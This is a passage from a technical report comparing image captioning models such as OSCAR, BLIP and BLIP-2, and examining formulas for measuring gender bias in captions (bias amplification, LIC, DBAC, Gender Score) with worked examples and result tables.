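To produce captions, Li and colleagues fine-tuned BLIP-2 on COCO for five epochs. The language model stayed frozen, but this time they trained the image encoder along with the query transformer, which raised the number of trained parameters to 1.1 billion. They report these results, all from cross-entropy training without a CIDEr stage:

| Model | Parameters trained | BLEU-4, COCO | CIDEr, COCO | CIDEr, NoCaps |
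|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR large | 345 million | 37.4 | 127.8 | 80.9 |
| BLIP large | 446 million | 40.4 | 136.7 | 113.2 |
| BLIP-2 with OPT 2.7B | 1.1 billion | 43.7 | 145.8 | 119.7 |
| BLIP-2 with OPT 6.7B | 1.1 billion | 43.5 | 145.2 | 121.0 |
| BLIP-2 with FlanT5-XL | 1.1 billion | 42.4 | 144.5 | 121.6 |

The biggest jump is 32 points on NoCaps, from OSCAR to BLIP. BLIP has both a different design and a much larger training set than OSCAR, so we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

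Within BLIP-2, the choice of language model hardly affects the caption scores, and the smallest model has the best CIDEr on COCO. One likely reason is that fine-tuning on COCO teaches all the versions to write similar short, conventional sentences. The choice matters far more for answering questions about pictures. Without fine-tuning, the version with FlanT5-XL answered 63.0% correctly on a standard test, and the one with OPT 2.7B answered 52.3%.

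Sabir and Padró used the OPT 2.7B version of BLIP-2 with the larger image encoder, ViT-g. They list the encoder at 1.84 billion parameters, but the BLIP-2 paper's total for the whole model is 3.8 billion, which leaves only about 1 billion for the encoder. Their captions come from the fine-tuned model, so the image encoder had also been trained on COCO, even though BLIP-2 is known for keeping parts of the model frozen.

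### What changes when a general language model writes

BLIP's decoder started from BERT's weights and learned to write from image-text pairs. OPT, a language model used in BLIP-2, had already learned which words tend to follow which from a huge amount of text, and BLIP-2's training leaves it unchanged. To choose each word, OPT combines those tendencies with the 32 visual vectors. When the vectors contain little information about a detail such as the gender of a person seen from behind, OPT's tendencies have more influence on the word.

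The prompt also affects BLIP-2's captions. For captioning, Li and colleagues start the text with "a photo of", which a plain noun phrase naturally follows. The model can also follow other prompts, and the paper's examples include conversations about a picture and a story based on one. BLIP-2 therefore has no single caption style, and a result obtained with one prompt may not hold for another.

Fine-tuning has a strong effect on wording even though the language model's weights stay fixed. Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning*, counted the distinct three-word sequences in a million sampled captions:

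| Captioner | Distinct three-word sequences | CIDEr, NoCaps | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP large, fine-tuned on COCO | 2.82 million | 113.2 | 0.698 |
| BLIP-2, before fine-tuning | 2.72 million | 80.6 | 0.737 |
| BLIP-2, fine-tuned on COCO | 1.97 million | 119.7 | 0.711 |

Fine-tuning BLIP-2 reduced the number of distinct sequences by 28% and raised CIDEr by 39 points, while CLIPScore fell slightly. The captions became more like the human references and each other, but didn't match the pictures any better. The query transformer and image encoder must have learned to produce vectors that steer the language model towards COCO's phrasing. The fine-tuned BLIP-2 also wrote less varied captions than the fine-tuned BLIP, so a larger language model doesn't guarantee more variety.

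Li and colleagues discuss bias only briefly. They write that BLIP-2 inherits the risks of its language model because it uses frozen models. These risks include offensive language, social bias and leaks of private information. They suggest using instructions to guide what the model generates, or training on a dataset without the harmful content. They did not measure bias in the captions or test either remedy.

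The warning about the language model is reasonable but incomplete. The COCO captions and BLIP's synthetic captions could also introduce bias, which a less biased language model would not remove. In Sabir and Padró's counts, BLIP-2 has the same gender skew as BLIP, 66%, even though a very different language model generates its captions.

### How current models are built

BLIP-2's basic layout is still common. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, a July 2026 paper, describes the typical vision-language model as an image encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder turns the picture into vectors, the projector transforms them, and the language model processes the result together with the text.

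Models differ mainly in how they connect image features to the language model. *Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes models that project image features directly into the language model's input, such as LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, from those that use learned queries, such as BLIP-2 and Qwen-VL. A third group, which includes Flamingo and CogVLM, mixes image and text inside several layers of the language model.

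*Youtu-VL* (2026), a recent example of projection, encodes pictures at their original resolution. Its projector joins each two-by-two block of neighbouring patches, and two further layers convert the result for the language model. A picture with 1,024 patches would give the language model 256 vectors, and a larger picture would give it more. BLIP-2 always passes on 32 vectors, so small details are more likely to reach the language model in Youtu-VL.

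Most models now update the image encoder and language model together on pictures and text, according to Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*. They returned to the frozen approach to test it with a much larger language model. They trained only a projector of 50 million parameters between an image encoder and GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters. The combination scored 71.4% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about pictures, on which BLIP-2 scored 34.0%.

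However, GLM-5.2 scored 63.6% on the same questions without the pictures, so most of the improvement over BLIP-2 came from the language model's knowledge. Exam questions contain more clues than a caption prompt does, but the result shows how much a strong language model can supply without an image.

Lee and colleagues also looked at which part of the system recognises an object. For a photograph of a dog on grass, they could already read "dog" from the vectors for the dog's patches at layer 12 of the language model's 78. A simple classifier could separate object from background using the projector's output alone. They conclude that the visual side supplies the concepts and the language model translates them into words. If the same holds for people, the image encoder and projector would strongly influence whether a caption mentions a man or a woman, but the experiment did not cover gender.

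### BLIP's captions as training data for other models

Other groups soon used the two models to caption web pictures in bulk. LAION-COCO contains 600 million pictures with captions that BLIP generated and CLIP models ranked. Nguyen and colleagues used BLIP-2 to caption pools of up to 1.28 billion web pictures, trained new CLIP models on the results and released the captions.

With 128 million pictures, the best mix used web text for the 30% of pairs whose text and picture matched best, and BLIP-2 captions for the rest if they matched the pictures well enough. This raised accuracy by 2% on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects, and by 4% on average over 38 tasks, compared with the best method that only filtered web text. Adding synthetic captions also more than doubled the score for finding the right picture or caption.

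CLIP models trained on captions from the fine-tuned BLIP-2 did better at retrieval than those trained on captions from the version without fine-tuning, but their ImageNet accuracy was lower, at 22.7% against 28.1%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that less varied captions caused the lower accuracy, which agrees with the BLIP team's account of nucleus sampling. A typical BLIP-2 caption had more words about visible things than a typical web text, but the web texts as a whole were more varied. At the largest scale, the benefit on ImageNet shrank to 1.2%, possibly because the generated captions added little new information.

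Nguyen and colleagues also warn that generated captions inherit the captioner's biases, and that training new models on them can amplify those biases. BLIP-2 was itself trained on BLIP's captions, and was then used to generate captions for other models.

Newer models now do most of this work. *From Pixels to Prose* (Singla, Yue and colleagues, 2024) used Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro to write the 16 million captions in PixelProse. They average 106 words, compared with 19 for the original web texts. *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025) introduced Hunyuan-Recap100M, a larger set of rewritten captions. A model trained on 20 million of them did better in 14 of 20 test categories than models trained on other datasets of that size.

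Repetition in synthetic captions is still a problem. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) found that synthetic video captions improved retrieval but made video classification less accurate. The researchers suspected that repetitive phrasing was the cause, so they had a language model rewrite the captions.

BLIP is still used, though not always to generate captions. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026) kept BLIP's image encoder frozen and retrained its text encoder to match pictures with longer descriptions. Qwen2-VL generated the training captions.

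## How is gender bias in a caption measured?

Researchers measure gender bias in captions with several formulas, which can rank the same models in almost opposite orders. Some formulas are based only on the gender words, while others are based on what else the captions mention.

We can compare them using an invented set of 20 photographs, each showing one person (12 men and 8 women). Half contain an umbrella. A human has captioned every photograph, always giving the right gender and mentioning any umbrella. The model's captions contain a few mistakes.

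| Pictures | Number | The model's captions |
|---|---|---|
| Men with an umbrella | 4 | 2 "man" with umbrella, 1 "woman" with umbrella, 1 "man" without umbrella |
| Men without an umbrella | 8 | 7 "man", 1 "person", none with umbrella |
| Women with an umbrella | 6 | 6 "woman" with umbrella |
| Women without an umbrella | 2 | 1 "woman" without umbrella, 1 "woman" with an umbrella that isn't there |

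### Counting and checking the gender words

The simplest measure is the man-to-woman ratio:

ratio = captions with a man-word / captions with a woman-word

The human captions have a ratio of 12/8, or 1.5. The model uses a man-word in ten captions and a woman-word in nine, so its ratio is 1.11. Gender skew expresses the same information as ratio / (1 + ratio), which is 60% for the human captions and 53% for the model's. Burns and colleagues divide women by men instead, so a higher ratio in their results means more women relative to men.

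The model's ratio is closer to 1 only because it called one man a woman and another a person. The ideal ratio is 1 if the goal is to mention men and women equally, or 1.5 if the goal is for captions to match these pictures.

Gender error checks each caption against the person's label:

error = captions with the wrong gender word / all captions

The model has one such caption in 20, or 5%. "Person" doesn't count as an error, because Burns and colleagues wanted models to use neutral words when the gender isn't obvious.

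Xiang and colleagues calculate the error rate separately for men and women and subtract one from the other. Here the model gets 1 of 12 men wrong (8.3%) and none of the women, so the gap is 8.3 percentage points. They also report a reveal rate, the share of captions that mention a gender. It is 92% for the men and 100% for the women.

The gender gap depends heavily on the task. In 2026 tests, MiniCPM-o 2.6 had almost no gap on COCO captions (0.09 points). Another test used photographs of people at work and compared the probabilities of "his" and "her" after a phrase such as "The doctor and". When a second person was in the picture, the model's error rate was 45 points higher for women than for men. Phi-3.5-vision also had a gap of 0.09 points on COCO, but on the pronoun test its error rate was 36 points higher for men. One likely reason for the difference between the tasks is that the pronoun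 test has no neutral answer. A small gap in captions therefore doesn't rule out a strong preference when the model has to choose between "his" and "her".

*BioPro* measures the share of captions that contain a gendered word. This share should be low for pictures in which nobody can tell the gender, and close to the original model's for pictures with a clear gender. Together, the two figures show whether a model leaves out gendered words only when the gender is unclear or has stopped using them altogether.

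A model can choose the correct gender word based on the wrong evidence. Burns and colleagues therefore made heat maps of the image regions that most affected the word "man" or "woman", and checked whether the strongest point fell on the person. In one of their examples, a model got the gender right without relying on the person. This test requires an outline of every person, and its reliability depends on how well the heat map shows which parts of the image the model uses.

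### Ties between gender and objects

A model can also connect gender too strongly with other things in the picture. Zhao and colleagues measured this in 2017 with a co-occurrence score. If c(o, g) is the number of captions that mention object o and gender g together, then

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

where the sum runs over all genders g′. In the human captions, six of the ten umbrellas go with "woman", so b(umbrella, woman) = 0.60. The model also mentions ten umbrellas, eight of them with "woman", which gives 0.80.

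Bias amplification is the average increase in this score from the training data to the model's output. It covers only the pairs in which the gender already has more than its equal share:

BA = (1/|O|) Σ [b_model(o, g) − b_train(o, g)], over pairs with b_train(o, g) > 1/|G|

|O| is the number of objects and |G| the number of genders. If the human captions stand in for the training data and the umbrella is the only object, BA is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. In Zhao and colleagues' own experiment on COCO, objects with a strong lean towards one gender (above 0.7) had an average amplification of 0.081, more than twice the overall average of 0.036.

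*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) identifies problems with this formula. It ignores pairs with a negative association, so it can miss or underestimate a change. It also ignores how many men and women the dataset contains. Men appear in 56% of the COCO pictures with an oven, so the formula treats ovens as associated with men. But men make up about 71% of the whole dataset, so they are underrepresented in the oven pictures. When the 2017 model predicted even fewer men with ovens, the formula counted this as a reduction in bias.

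The third problem is that the formula mixes two kinds of mistake. The umbrella score rose partly because the model called a man with an umbrella a woman. It also rose because the model gave a woman an umbrella she didn't have and left out a man's umbrella. Wang and Russakovsky separate these with two differences:

- object to gender: Δ = P(model says g | o is in the picture) − P(g | o)
- gender to object: Δ = P(model mentions o | person is g) − P(o | g)

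An object is counted as going with a gender if P(g, o) > P(g)P(o), meaning that the pair is more common than it would be by chance. The score is the average of Δ over all pairs of gender and object, with the sign of Δ flipped for pairs that don't meet this condition.

In the example, women with umbrellas make up 30% of the pictures, while chance would give 40% × 50% = 20%, so umbrellas go with women. The calculation is then:

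- Object to gender: in the ten pictures with an umbrella, the model says "woman" seven times instead of six (+0.10) and "man" three times instead of four (−0.10). After the sign flip for men, the average is 0.10.
- Gender to object: the model mentions an umbrella for seven of the eight women instead of six (+0.125), and for three of the twelve men instead of four (−0.083). After the sign flip, the average is 0.104.

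The arrows describe conditional probabilities and don't prove causation, but they help to locate a problem. Zhao and colleagues had found that men's share of keyboard predictions rose from 70% to 83%. Wang and Russakovsky showed that the model recognised too few keyboards in pictures of men. The problem was its prediction of gender, because it predicted "man" too often when a keyboard was present (78% instead of 70%).

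The 2017 model predicted "man" too often, for 75.6% of the pictures when the correct share was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the model's cut-off so that the shares matched, bias amplification on the test pictures fell from 0.040 to 0.001. So nearly all of the amplification measured with the old formula came from how often the model predicted "man" overall, rather than from individual objects.

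The measured amplification also depends on the baseline. In a test of a text model that filled in pronouns for occupations, the same outputs scored +0.137 when compared with an equal split of "he" and "she", but −0.125 when compared with US labour statistics.

### LIC, step by step

The measures described so far need a list of objects or words to count, and they treat "cooking" and "making dinner" as unrelated. LIC (Leakage for Image Captioning), which Hirota and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the whole sentence. It tests whether someone who can't see the gender words in a caption could still guess the gender of the person in the image, and whether this is easier with generated captions than with human-written ones.

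1. Masking. A program replaces every word on a list of gender words, such as "woman", "waitress", "he" and "cowboy", with the same placeholder. "A woman in a red dress" becomes "a [gender] in a red dress".
2. Vocabulary alignment. People use more different words than captioning models do, and rare words can give away gender. In the human captions, the program therefore replaces every word that the model never uses with another placeholder. Without this step, the human captions might look more revealing just because their vocabulary is richer.
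3. Classification. Hirota and colleagues train one classifier on the human captions and another on the generated ones to predict the annotated gender. Their main classifier is an LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes text one word at a time. It starts from random weights because pretrained language models have gender associations of their own. They used equal numbers of men and women, with 5,966 pictures for training and 662 for testing, and averaged ten runs.
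4. Confidence weighting. Each correct guess counts by the classifier's confidence in it, and a wrong guess counts as zero.

If s(y) is the confidence for caption y, and N is the number of test captions, the score for the generated captions is

LIC_M = (1/N) Σ s(y) × [1 if the guess is right, 0 if it is wrong]

LIC_D is the same score for the human captions, and LIC = LIC_M − LIC_D. A positive LIC means that the model amplifies bias.

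Papers usually multiply these scores by 100, and an unbiased set of captions should then score 25. If the captions contain no clue to gender, the classifier is right half of the time because the groups are equal in size. Its confidence should also be 0.5, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Weighting by confidence separates a caption that only hints at a gender from one that strongly suggests it.

The figure of 25 assumes that the classifier's confidence is realistic. A classifier that had learned nothing useful but was always 90% confident would score 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, or 45. A score above 25 therefore doesn't prove bias by itself. Subtracting LIC_D removes some of this error if both classifiers are similarly overconfident.

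Removing four of the men without umbrellas from the umbrella example leaves eight men and eight women. We assume that "umbrella" is the only clue and that the classifier's confidence matches the actual proportions.

| Masked caption | Human captions: women, men | Sum of correct confidences | Model's captions: women, men | Sum of correct confidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions an umbrella | 6, 4 | 6 × 0.60 = 3.6 | 7, 3 | 7 × 0.70 = 4.9 |
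| Mentions no umbrella | 2, 4 | 4 × 0.67 = 2.7 | 1, 5 | 5 × 0.83 = 4.2 |
| Total / 16, times 100 | | 39.2 | | 56.7 |

LIC is 56.7 − 39.2 = 17.5. The model called a man a woman, but this error does not affect the result because the program masks the gender word and the classifier predicts the annotated gender. Only the missing umbrella and the invented one affect it. LIC and gender error measure different things, so a model could score high on one and low on the other.

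Each measure answers a different question about the 20 pictures:

| Measure | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Man-to-woman ratio | How often do captions mention men compared with women? | 1.11 (human captions: 1.50) |
| Gender error | How often is the gender word wrong? | 5% |
| Error gap | Does the model get one gender wrong more often? | 8.3 points higher for men |
| Co-occurrence | What share of the umbrellas go with "woman"? | 0.80 (human captions: 0.60) |
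| Bias amplification | How much stronger is that tie than in the training data? | 0.20 |
| Directional, object to gender | When there is an umbrella, does the model say "woman" too often? | 0.10 |
| Directional, gender to object | When the person is a woman, does the model mention an umbrella too often? | 0.10 |
| LIC | Does the rest of the caption reveal gender more than in human captions? | 17.5 |

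Sabir and Padró's Gender Score instead estimates how strongly a caption and the objects in its picture are associated with a man or a woman.

### Nine captioners, different rankings

In 2022, Hirota and colleagues applied most of these measures to nine captioning models, of which OSCAR is the only one of this report's four main models. NIC, SAT, FC, Att2in and UpDn are older systems, and OSCAR's developers call UpDn "BUTD". "Transformer" is a captioner without vision-language pretraining. NIC+ is NIC with extra training on pictures of men and women, and NIC+Equalizer adds Burns and colleagues' method for making gender words depend on the person's appearance.

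| Model | Error, % | LIC | LIC_M | BA | Gender to object | Object to gender | Ratio | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | 1.4 | 9.2 | 48.5 | 1.52 | 0.19 | 3.18 | 2.06 | 40.4 |
| Transformer | 3.6 | 8.7 | 48.4 | 1.22 | 0.12 | 3.25 | 2.18 | 32.3 |
| UpDn | 3.7 | 9.0 | 48.0 | 2.78 | 0.28 | 3.61 | 2.15 | 36.5 |
| Att2in | 4.1 | 7.6 | 45.9 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 3.60 | 2.06 | 33.2 |
| SAT | 7.3 | 5.1 | 44.4 | 1.14 | 0.15 | 3.53 | 2.06 | 32.6 |
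| NIC+Equalizer | 7.7 | 11.8 | 51.3 | 5.08 | 0.20 | 3.05 | 1.91 | 27.4 |
| FC | 10.1 | 8.6 | 46.4 | 4.01 | 0.28 | 3.85 | 2.07 | 30.5 |
| NIC+ | 12.9 | 7.2 | 46.7 | 6.07 | 0.17 | 2.08 | 2.89 | 27.4 |
| NIC | 14.3 | 3.7 | 43.2 | 4.25 | 0.09 | 3.05 | 2.47 | 21.3 |

(The rows run from the lowest gender error to the highest, and the amplification scores are multiplied by 100.)

OSCAR has the lowest gender error, at 1.4%, but the second-highest LIC. NIC has the most gender errors and the lowest LIC. Ranking all nine models by both measures gives a correlation of −0.6, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. With only nine models, this correlation could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to substitute one measure for the other.

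The other columns also rank the models differently. Att2in has the lowest bias amplification by the 2017 formula but the highest gender-to-object score. NIC+ is worst by the 2017 formula but has the lowest object-to-gender score. Hirota and colleagues also applied the formulas to different sets of words, using 290 common words for the 2017 measure and COCO's object labels for the directional ones.

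The sizes of the values in the two directional columns are hard to compare. Most objects appear in very few pictures, so a large relative change in how often a model mentions one is a small change in percentage points. In Wang and Russakovsky's keyboard example, the share of men's pictures in which the model recognised a keyboard fell from 0.32% to 0.20%, a drop of more than a third but only 0.12 percentage points.

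Small differences in LIC mean little because the scores used to calculate it varied by about one point between runs. OSCAR's 9.2, UpDn's 9.0 and the Transformer's 8.7 are practically equal. LIC also depends on the classifier's language encoder. With a fine-tuned BERT instead of the LSTM, OSCAR's LIC was 4.9 and NIC's was −0.8, so NIC no longer amplified bias. NIC still had the lowest score and NIC+Equalizer the highest with all three encoders tested, so conclusions about these two models are better supported than conclusions about the models in between.

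### DBAC and the case against LIC

Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, argue that LIC can't show where bias enters. If a model too often generates "woman" for images containing a knife, training it on more pictures of men with knives could help. If it too often generates "knife" for images of women, it needs more pictures of women with other objects.

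Their measure, Directional Bias Amplification in Captioning (DBAC), combines a sentence classifier with the two directions. For gender to object, it masks the gender words and trains a classifier to guess gender, as LIC does. It then multiplies the classifier's quality Q by the ratio of two probabilities:

ω = Q × P(object in captions) / P(gender)

DBAC = (ω_model − ω_human) / (ω_model + ω_human)

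For the object-to-gender score, the program masks the object words instead, and the classifier predicts the objects. Both scores lie between −1 and 1, and a positive score means amplification.

One experiment shows why it helps to use whole sentences. Nair and colleagues chose human captions in which men and women appeared equally often with beds, frisbees and umbrellas, but with different verbs. For example, more of the men were lying on the bed and more of the women were sitting on it. Word-counting measures detected no bias even when the verbs were split 45 to 5. The classifiers in LIC and DBAC both detected a difference.

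In another experiment, they gradually hid the people in COCO pictures and had BLIP caption them. With less of the person visible, the model has to predict gender from the surroundings, so object-to-gender bias should increase. DBAC (multiplied by 100) rose from 10.0 to 33.4, while LIC went from 11.3 to 9.0, then 10.8 and 0.1.

Nair and colleagues count this result against LIC, but it has another explanation. LIC ignores the gender word, which is where object-to-gender bias appears. When the person is hidden from the model, its choice of other words can also depend less on the person's actual gender, so one would expect LIC to fall. Wang and Russakovsky found a similar pattern with an object classifier, where hiding the people raised the object-to-gender score and lowered the gender-to-object score. The experiment shows that LIC is unsuitable for measuring object-to-gender bias, but it doesn't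 show that LIC fails to measure what it was designed for.

Their objection to vocabulary alignment is stronger. If one human caption describes someone changing a tire, another describes someone changing a diaper, and the model uses neither word, LIC turns both into "a [gender] changing a [unknown]", which removes the clue to gender. Nair and colleagues instead replace each missing word with the closest one the model does use, such as "wheel" for "tire". This raised LIC's score for the human captions by 4% to 6% on average, and by 6% to 9% for those aligned with OSCAR's vocabulary. If the same rise applied to the human score in the 2022 study, OSCAR's LIC would fall from 9.2 to between 6 and 7. This is only a rough estimate because the two studies used different set-ups, but LIC probably overstates amplification.

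They also report that DBAC varies about 84% less than LIC across six classifiers trained from scratch. That figure exaggerates the difference because they divide the variation by the average score, and LIC's average is sometimes almost zero. For OSCAR, LIC ranged from −1.5 to 3.9 and averaged about −0.1. The change of sign is still a problem, because OSCAR appears to amplify bias with one classifier and reduce it with another. DBAC was positive for OSCAR with all six.

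All 13 captioners in the study have a negative gender-to-object DBAC score, which Nair and colleagues interpret as a reduction in bias. But a captioner can also get a negative score by leaving objects out, because the formula includes how often captions mention an object. If a model mentions it half as often as people do, for men and women alike, and the classifier does equally well, the score is (0.5 − 1) / (0.5 + 1) = −0.33. BLIP's object-to-gender score is +10.0 in the main results but −10.0 in the appendix, so it's unclear from the paper whether BLIP amplifies this kind of bias.

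### Clues in the test pictures

The pictures can distort a measure of bias, because men and women appear in different surroundings. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025), Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues trained classifiers to predict gender from one feature of a COCO picture at a time, using equal numbers of men and women. The classifiers were 76.3% accurate with a list of the detected objects, 60.9% with the background after the person was blacked out, and 56.3% with a tiny version of the picture that preserved only its colours. Lighting gave 51.0%, about the same as guessing.

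The researchers then changed these features slightly and measured bias again. They asked newer models questions such as "Is this person selfish?" and compared how often the answer was "yes" for men and for women. For LLaVA-OneVision on COCO, hiding 10% of the objects changed this difference by 31%, and a weak blur of the background changed it by 166%. Changes in lighting changed it by no more than about 8%. A study with human participants confirmed that the edits didn't affect which gender people saw.

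On another dataset, hiding some objects also changed the models' ranking, moving Qwen2-VL from least biased to second most biased. The researchers recommend reporting how much a bias score changes under such edits along with the score itself.

The percentages can mislead, because a small difference between men and women can double and still be small. The study tested question answering and image search, not captions, but its result on object lists still matters for LIC. If gender can be guessed from the objects alone three times out of four, it can also be guessed from an accurate caption that names them, and a model can't score 25 unless it leaves some of them out. The human captions in the umbrella example contained no mistakes and still scored 39.2. Clues from objects might also explain part of OSCAR's high LIC, since a model that recognises more objects can include more of these clues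 in its captions.

### When the quality score prefers the wrong gender

Researchers often use CLIPScore to check caption quality, but the score has gender associations. In *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023) collected 92,049 pictures of people with various professions, activities and objects. For each picture, they wrote two captions that differed only in the gender word, such as "a woman who is reading" and "a man who is reading", and checked which scored higher. In one example, CLIPScore gave the wrong caption 0.75 and the right one 0.72.

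For 55% of the professions, activities and objects, CLIPScore picked the right caption significantly more often for one gender than for the other. It did better with women for "washing" and "necklace", and with men for "miner" and "basketball". These gaps don't mean that CLIPScore was usually wrong. CIDEr, BLEU and similar scores showed no such difference, but this was guaranteed because they compare a caption with a human reference, and each reference in this test contained the right gender word.

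CLIPScore can miss an improvement. Qiu and colleagues corrected the wrong gender words in captions from a model called FIBER. The average CLIPScore stayed at 66.2, and the uncorrected captions scored higher in 53.7% of direct comparisons.

Training a model to get a higher CLIPScore can also increase its gender errors. When the researchers trained FIBER this way, its gender error rate on their pictures rose from 6.3% to 6.8%. On COCO it rose from 1.4% to 1.6%, a change too small to be sure of, while training with CIDEr lowered it to 1.2%.

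Adding the two scores together removed the measured bias, and the combined score agreed better with human judgements of quality than either score alone. But it needs human reference captions, so it loses CLIPScore's main advantage and cannot be used for most web pictures, including those in BLIP-2's training set. BLIP-2's training used CLIP to choose among synthetic captions for those pictures, and where the captions gave a person different genders, CLIP may sometimes have selected one with the wrong gender.

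## Do the four models differ in gender skew?

The four models hardly differ if we count the gender words in their captions. In counts from Sabir and Padró's comparison, published in December 2023, the gender skew is 69% for ViLBERT, 67% for OSCAR and BLIP, and 66% for BLIP-2, and chance alone could produce gaps of this size. Their own measure, the Gender Score, shows a larger difference, with 77% for ViLBERT and 68% for BLIP-2. However, it is calculated by hiding the gender word a model wrote and guessing a new one, and a language model without access to the picture produces the same ranking.

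### Seven captioners and three object classifiers

Sabir and Padró compared seven captioners on the Karpathy test split. Besides the four models in this report, they tested a transformer without vision-language pretraining, the 2019 captioner AoANet, and a captioner trained with CLIP's similarity score as a reward.

The four models were not compared under equal conditions. Sabir and Padró fine-tuned the large version of OSCAR themselves for 15 epochs, but used the published weights of BLIP and BLIP-2. The beam sizes for BLIP and BLIP-2 also differed. The ViLBERT captions come from the 2022 re-ranking work, and their generator is unknown. A difference in gender skew between two models could therefore come from the training, the decoding or the design.

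To identify the objects in each picture, they ran three classifiers: ResNet-152, which recognises 1,000 categories; a version of Faster R-CNN trained on COCO's 80 categories; and CLIP. They kept the top three objects from each, leaving out "person". They then dropped objects with a confidence below 0.2 and removed near-duplicates based on the similarity between names, as Sabir and colleagues had done for their caption dataset.

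The classifiers make mistakes. In the 2022 work, Sabir and colleagues show a kitchen that a classifier labelled "barbershop". Some categories are also closely tied to the person in the picture. The objects in the 2023 study include "ballplayer", which is a person, and "hoopskirt", which is probably worn by a woman.

### How the Gender Score works

The Gender Score borrows a formula that Blok, Medin and Osherson proposed in 2003 for how people revise a belief. If you learn that kittens can bite through wire, you should become more confident that jaguars can, because kittens are somewhat like jaguars and the news is surprising. Learning the same about tigers should raise your confidence less, because you probably believed it already. The size of the revision depends on how similar the two things are and how unexpected the evidence is.

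In the Gender Score, the belief is a caption with a particular gender word, and the evidence is an object in the picture:

P(g | c) = P(g)^α, where α = [(1 − sim) / (1 + sim)]^(1 − P(c))

- P(g) is the starting probability of the caption. GPT-2 reads the sentence with "man" or "woman" in it, without the picture, and the score uses the average probability of its words.
- sim is the similarity between the caption and the name of the object, according to Sentence-BERT, a model that turns texts into vectors. Sabir and Padró call it "cosine distance", but a higher value means that the two are closer.
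- P(c) is the probability of the object.

Since P(g) lies between 0 and 1, a smaller exponent α gives a higher score. When the similarity is 0, α is 1 and the score equals P(g). As the similarity approaches 1, α approaches 0 and the score approaches 1.

This example uses invented numbers for a caption about someone on a surfboard and the detected object "paddle". GPT-2 gives the "man" and "woman" versions of the caption the same starting probability, 0.2, and P(c) is 0.3. The similarity is 0.5 for the "man" version and 0.4 for the "woman" version.

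| | "man" | "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| (1 − sim) / (1 + sim) | 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.333 | 0.6 / 1.4 = 0.429 |
| α (the line above to the power of 0.7) | 0.463 | 0.553 |
| Score (0.2 to the power of α) | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The man-ratio is 0.47 / (0.47 + 0.41), or about 0.54, so the object tips the score slightly towards "man".

The starting probabilities also affect the scores. If both similarities were 0.5 but GPT-2 gave "man" a probability of 0.20 and "woman" 0.18, "man" would score 0.47 and "woman" 0.45, even though the object is no more closely associated with one than the other.

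P(c) is harder to interpret. In the original formula, it is how expected the evidence was. Sabir and Padró describe it in one place as how common the object is, which fits that meaning, and in another as the classifier's confidence. If it is the confidence, then oddly, the paddle counts for less when the classifier is surer that it is there. Raising P(c) from 0.3 to 0.9 in the example changes the two scores to 0.24 and 0.23 and lowers the man-ratio to 0.51.

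### Nearly even averages, uneven guesses

Sabir and Padró use the score in two ways, with very different results.

One way to use the score is to average it over the captions. ViLBERT's average is 0.217 for "man" and 0.207 for "woman", and BLIP-2's is 0.215 and 0.210. The man-ratio is 51% for all four models. Sabir and Padró got a similar result when they tried the score on Twitter profiles, where counting gave 55% men and the score gave 50%.

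They conclude that most objects have no strong gender bias. The averages are weak evidence for this, because strong biases toward men and toward women cancel out. The values are also bound to be close together, since the two versions of a caption differ by only one word.

A related test on the COCO training captions has the same weakness. Using GloVe, a set of word vectors, Sabir and Padró found that the average similarity between an object and a gender word was 0.175 for "man" and 0.169 for "woman". With a version of GloVe built to remove gender associations, the figures were 0.055 and 0.054. Both versions give a man-ratio of about 50%, which Sabir and Padró take as a sign that many objects are neutral. But a ratio that is about the same with and without gender associations isn't a good measure of them. The ratio also varied more with the choice of vectors, from 48% with word2vec to about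 60% with SimCSE, than with the choice of captioner.

The second use, which Sabir and Padró call Gender Score estimation, is to hide the gender word in a caption, calculate the scores for "man" and "woman", and guess the word with the higher score. Each guess counts equally, however small the difference between the scores. In an example from their conference slides, a caption about someone holding an umbrella in the rain scores 0.12 for "man" and 0.13 for "woman". That difference hardly affects an average, but it counts as a full guess for "woman". This is how the same score can give 51% by one method and 77% by the other.

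### The four models side by side

The table compares the gender words the models wrote with the guesses from Gender Score estimation. The figure after each ± is the standard error.

| Model | "man" written | "woman" written | Skew, counted | "man" guessed | "woman" guessed | Skew, guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 702 | 311 | 69.3% ± 1.4 | 526 | 161 | 76.6% ± 1.6 |
| OSCAR | 845 | 409 | 67.4% ± 1.3 | 630 | 237 | 72.7% ± 1.5 |
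| BLIP | 775 | 385 | 66.8% ± 1.4 | 554 | 240 | 69.8% ± 1.6 |
| BLIP-2 | 695 | 356 | 66.1% ± 1.5 | 498 | 239 | 67.6% ± 1.7 |

Sabir and Padró cut their ratios off after two decimals instead of rounding, so BLIP and BLIP-2 both appear as 0.66 in their paper. They don't report standard errors. Those in the table follow from the counts, with p as the skew and n as the number of gender words:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

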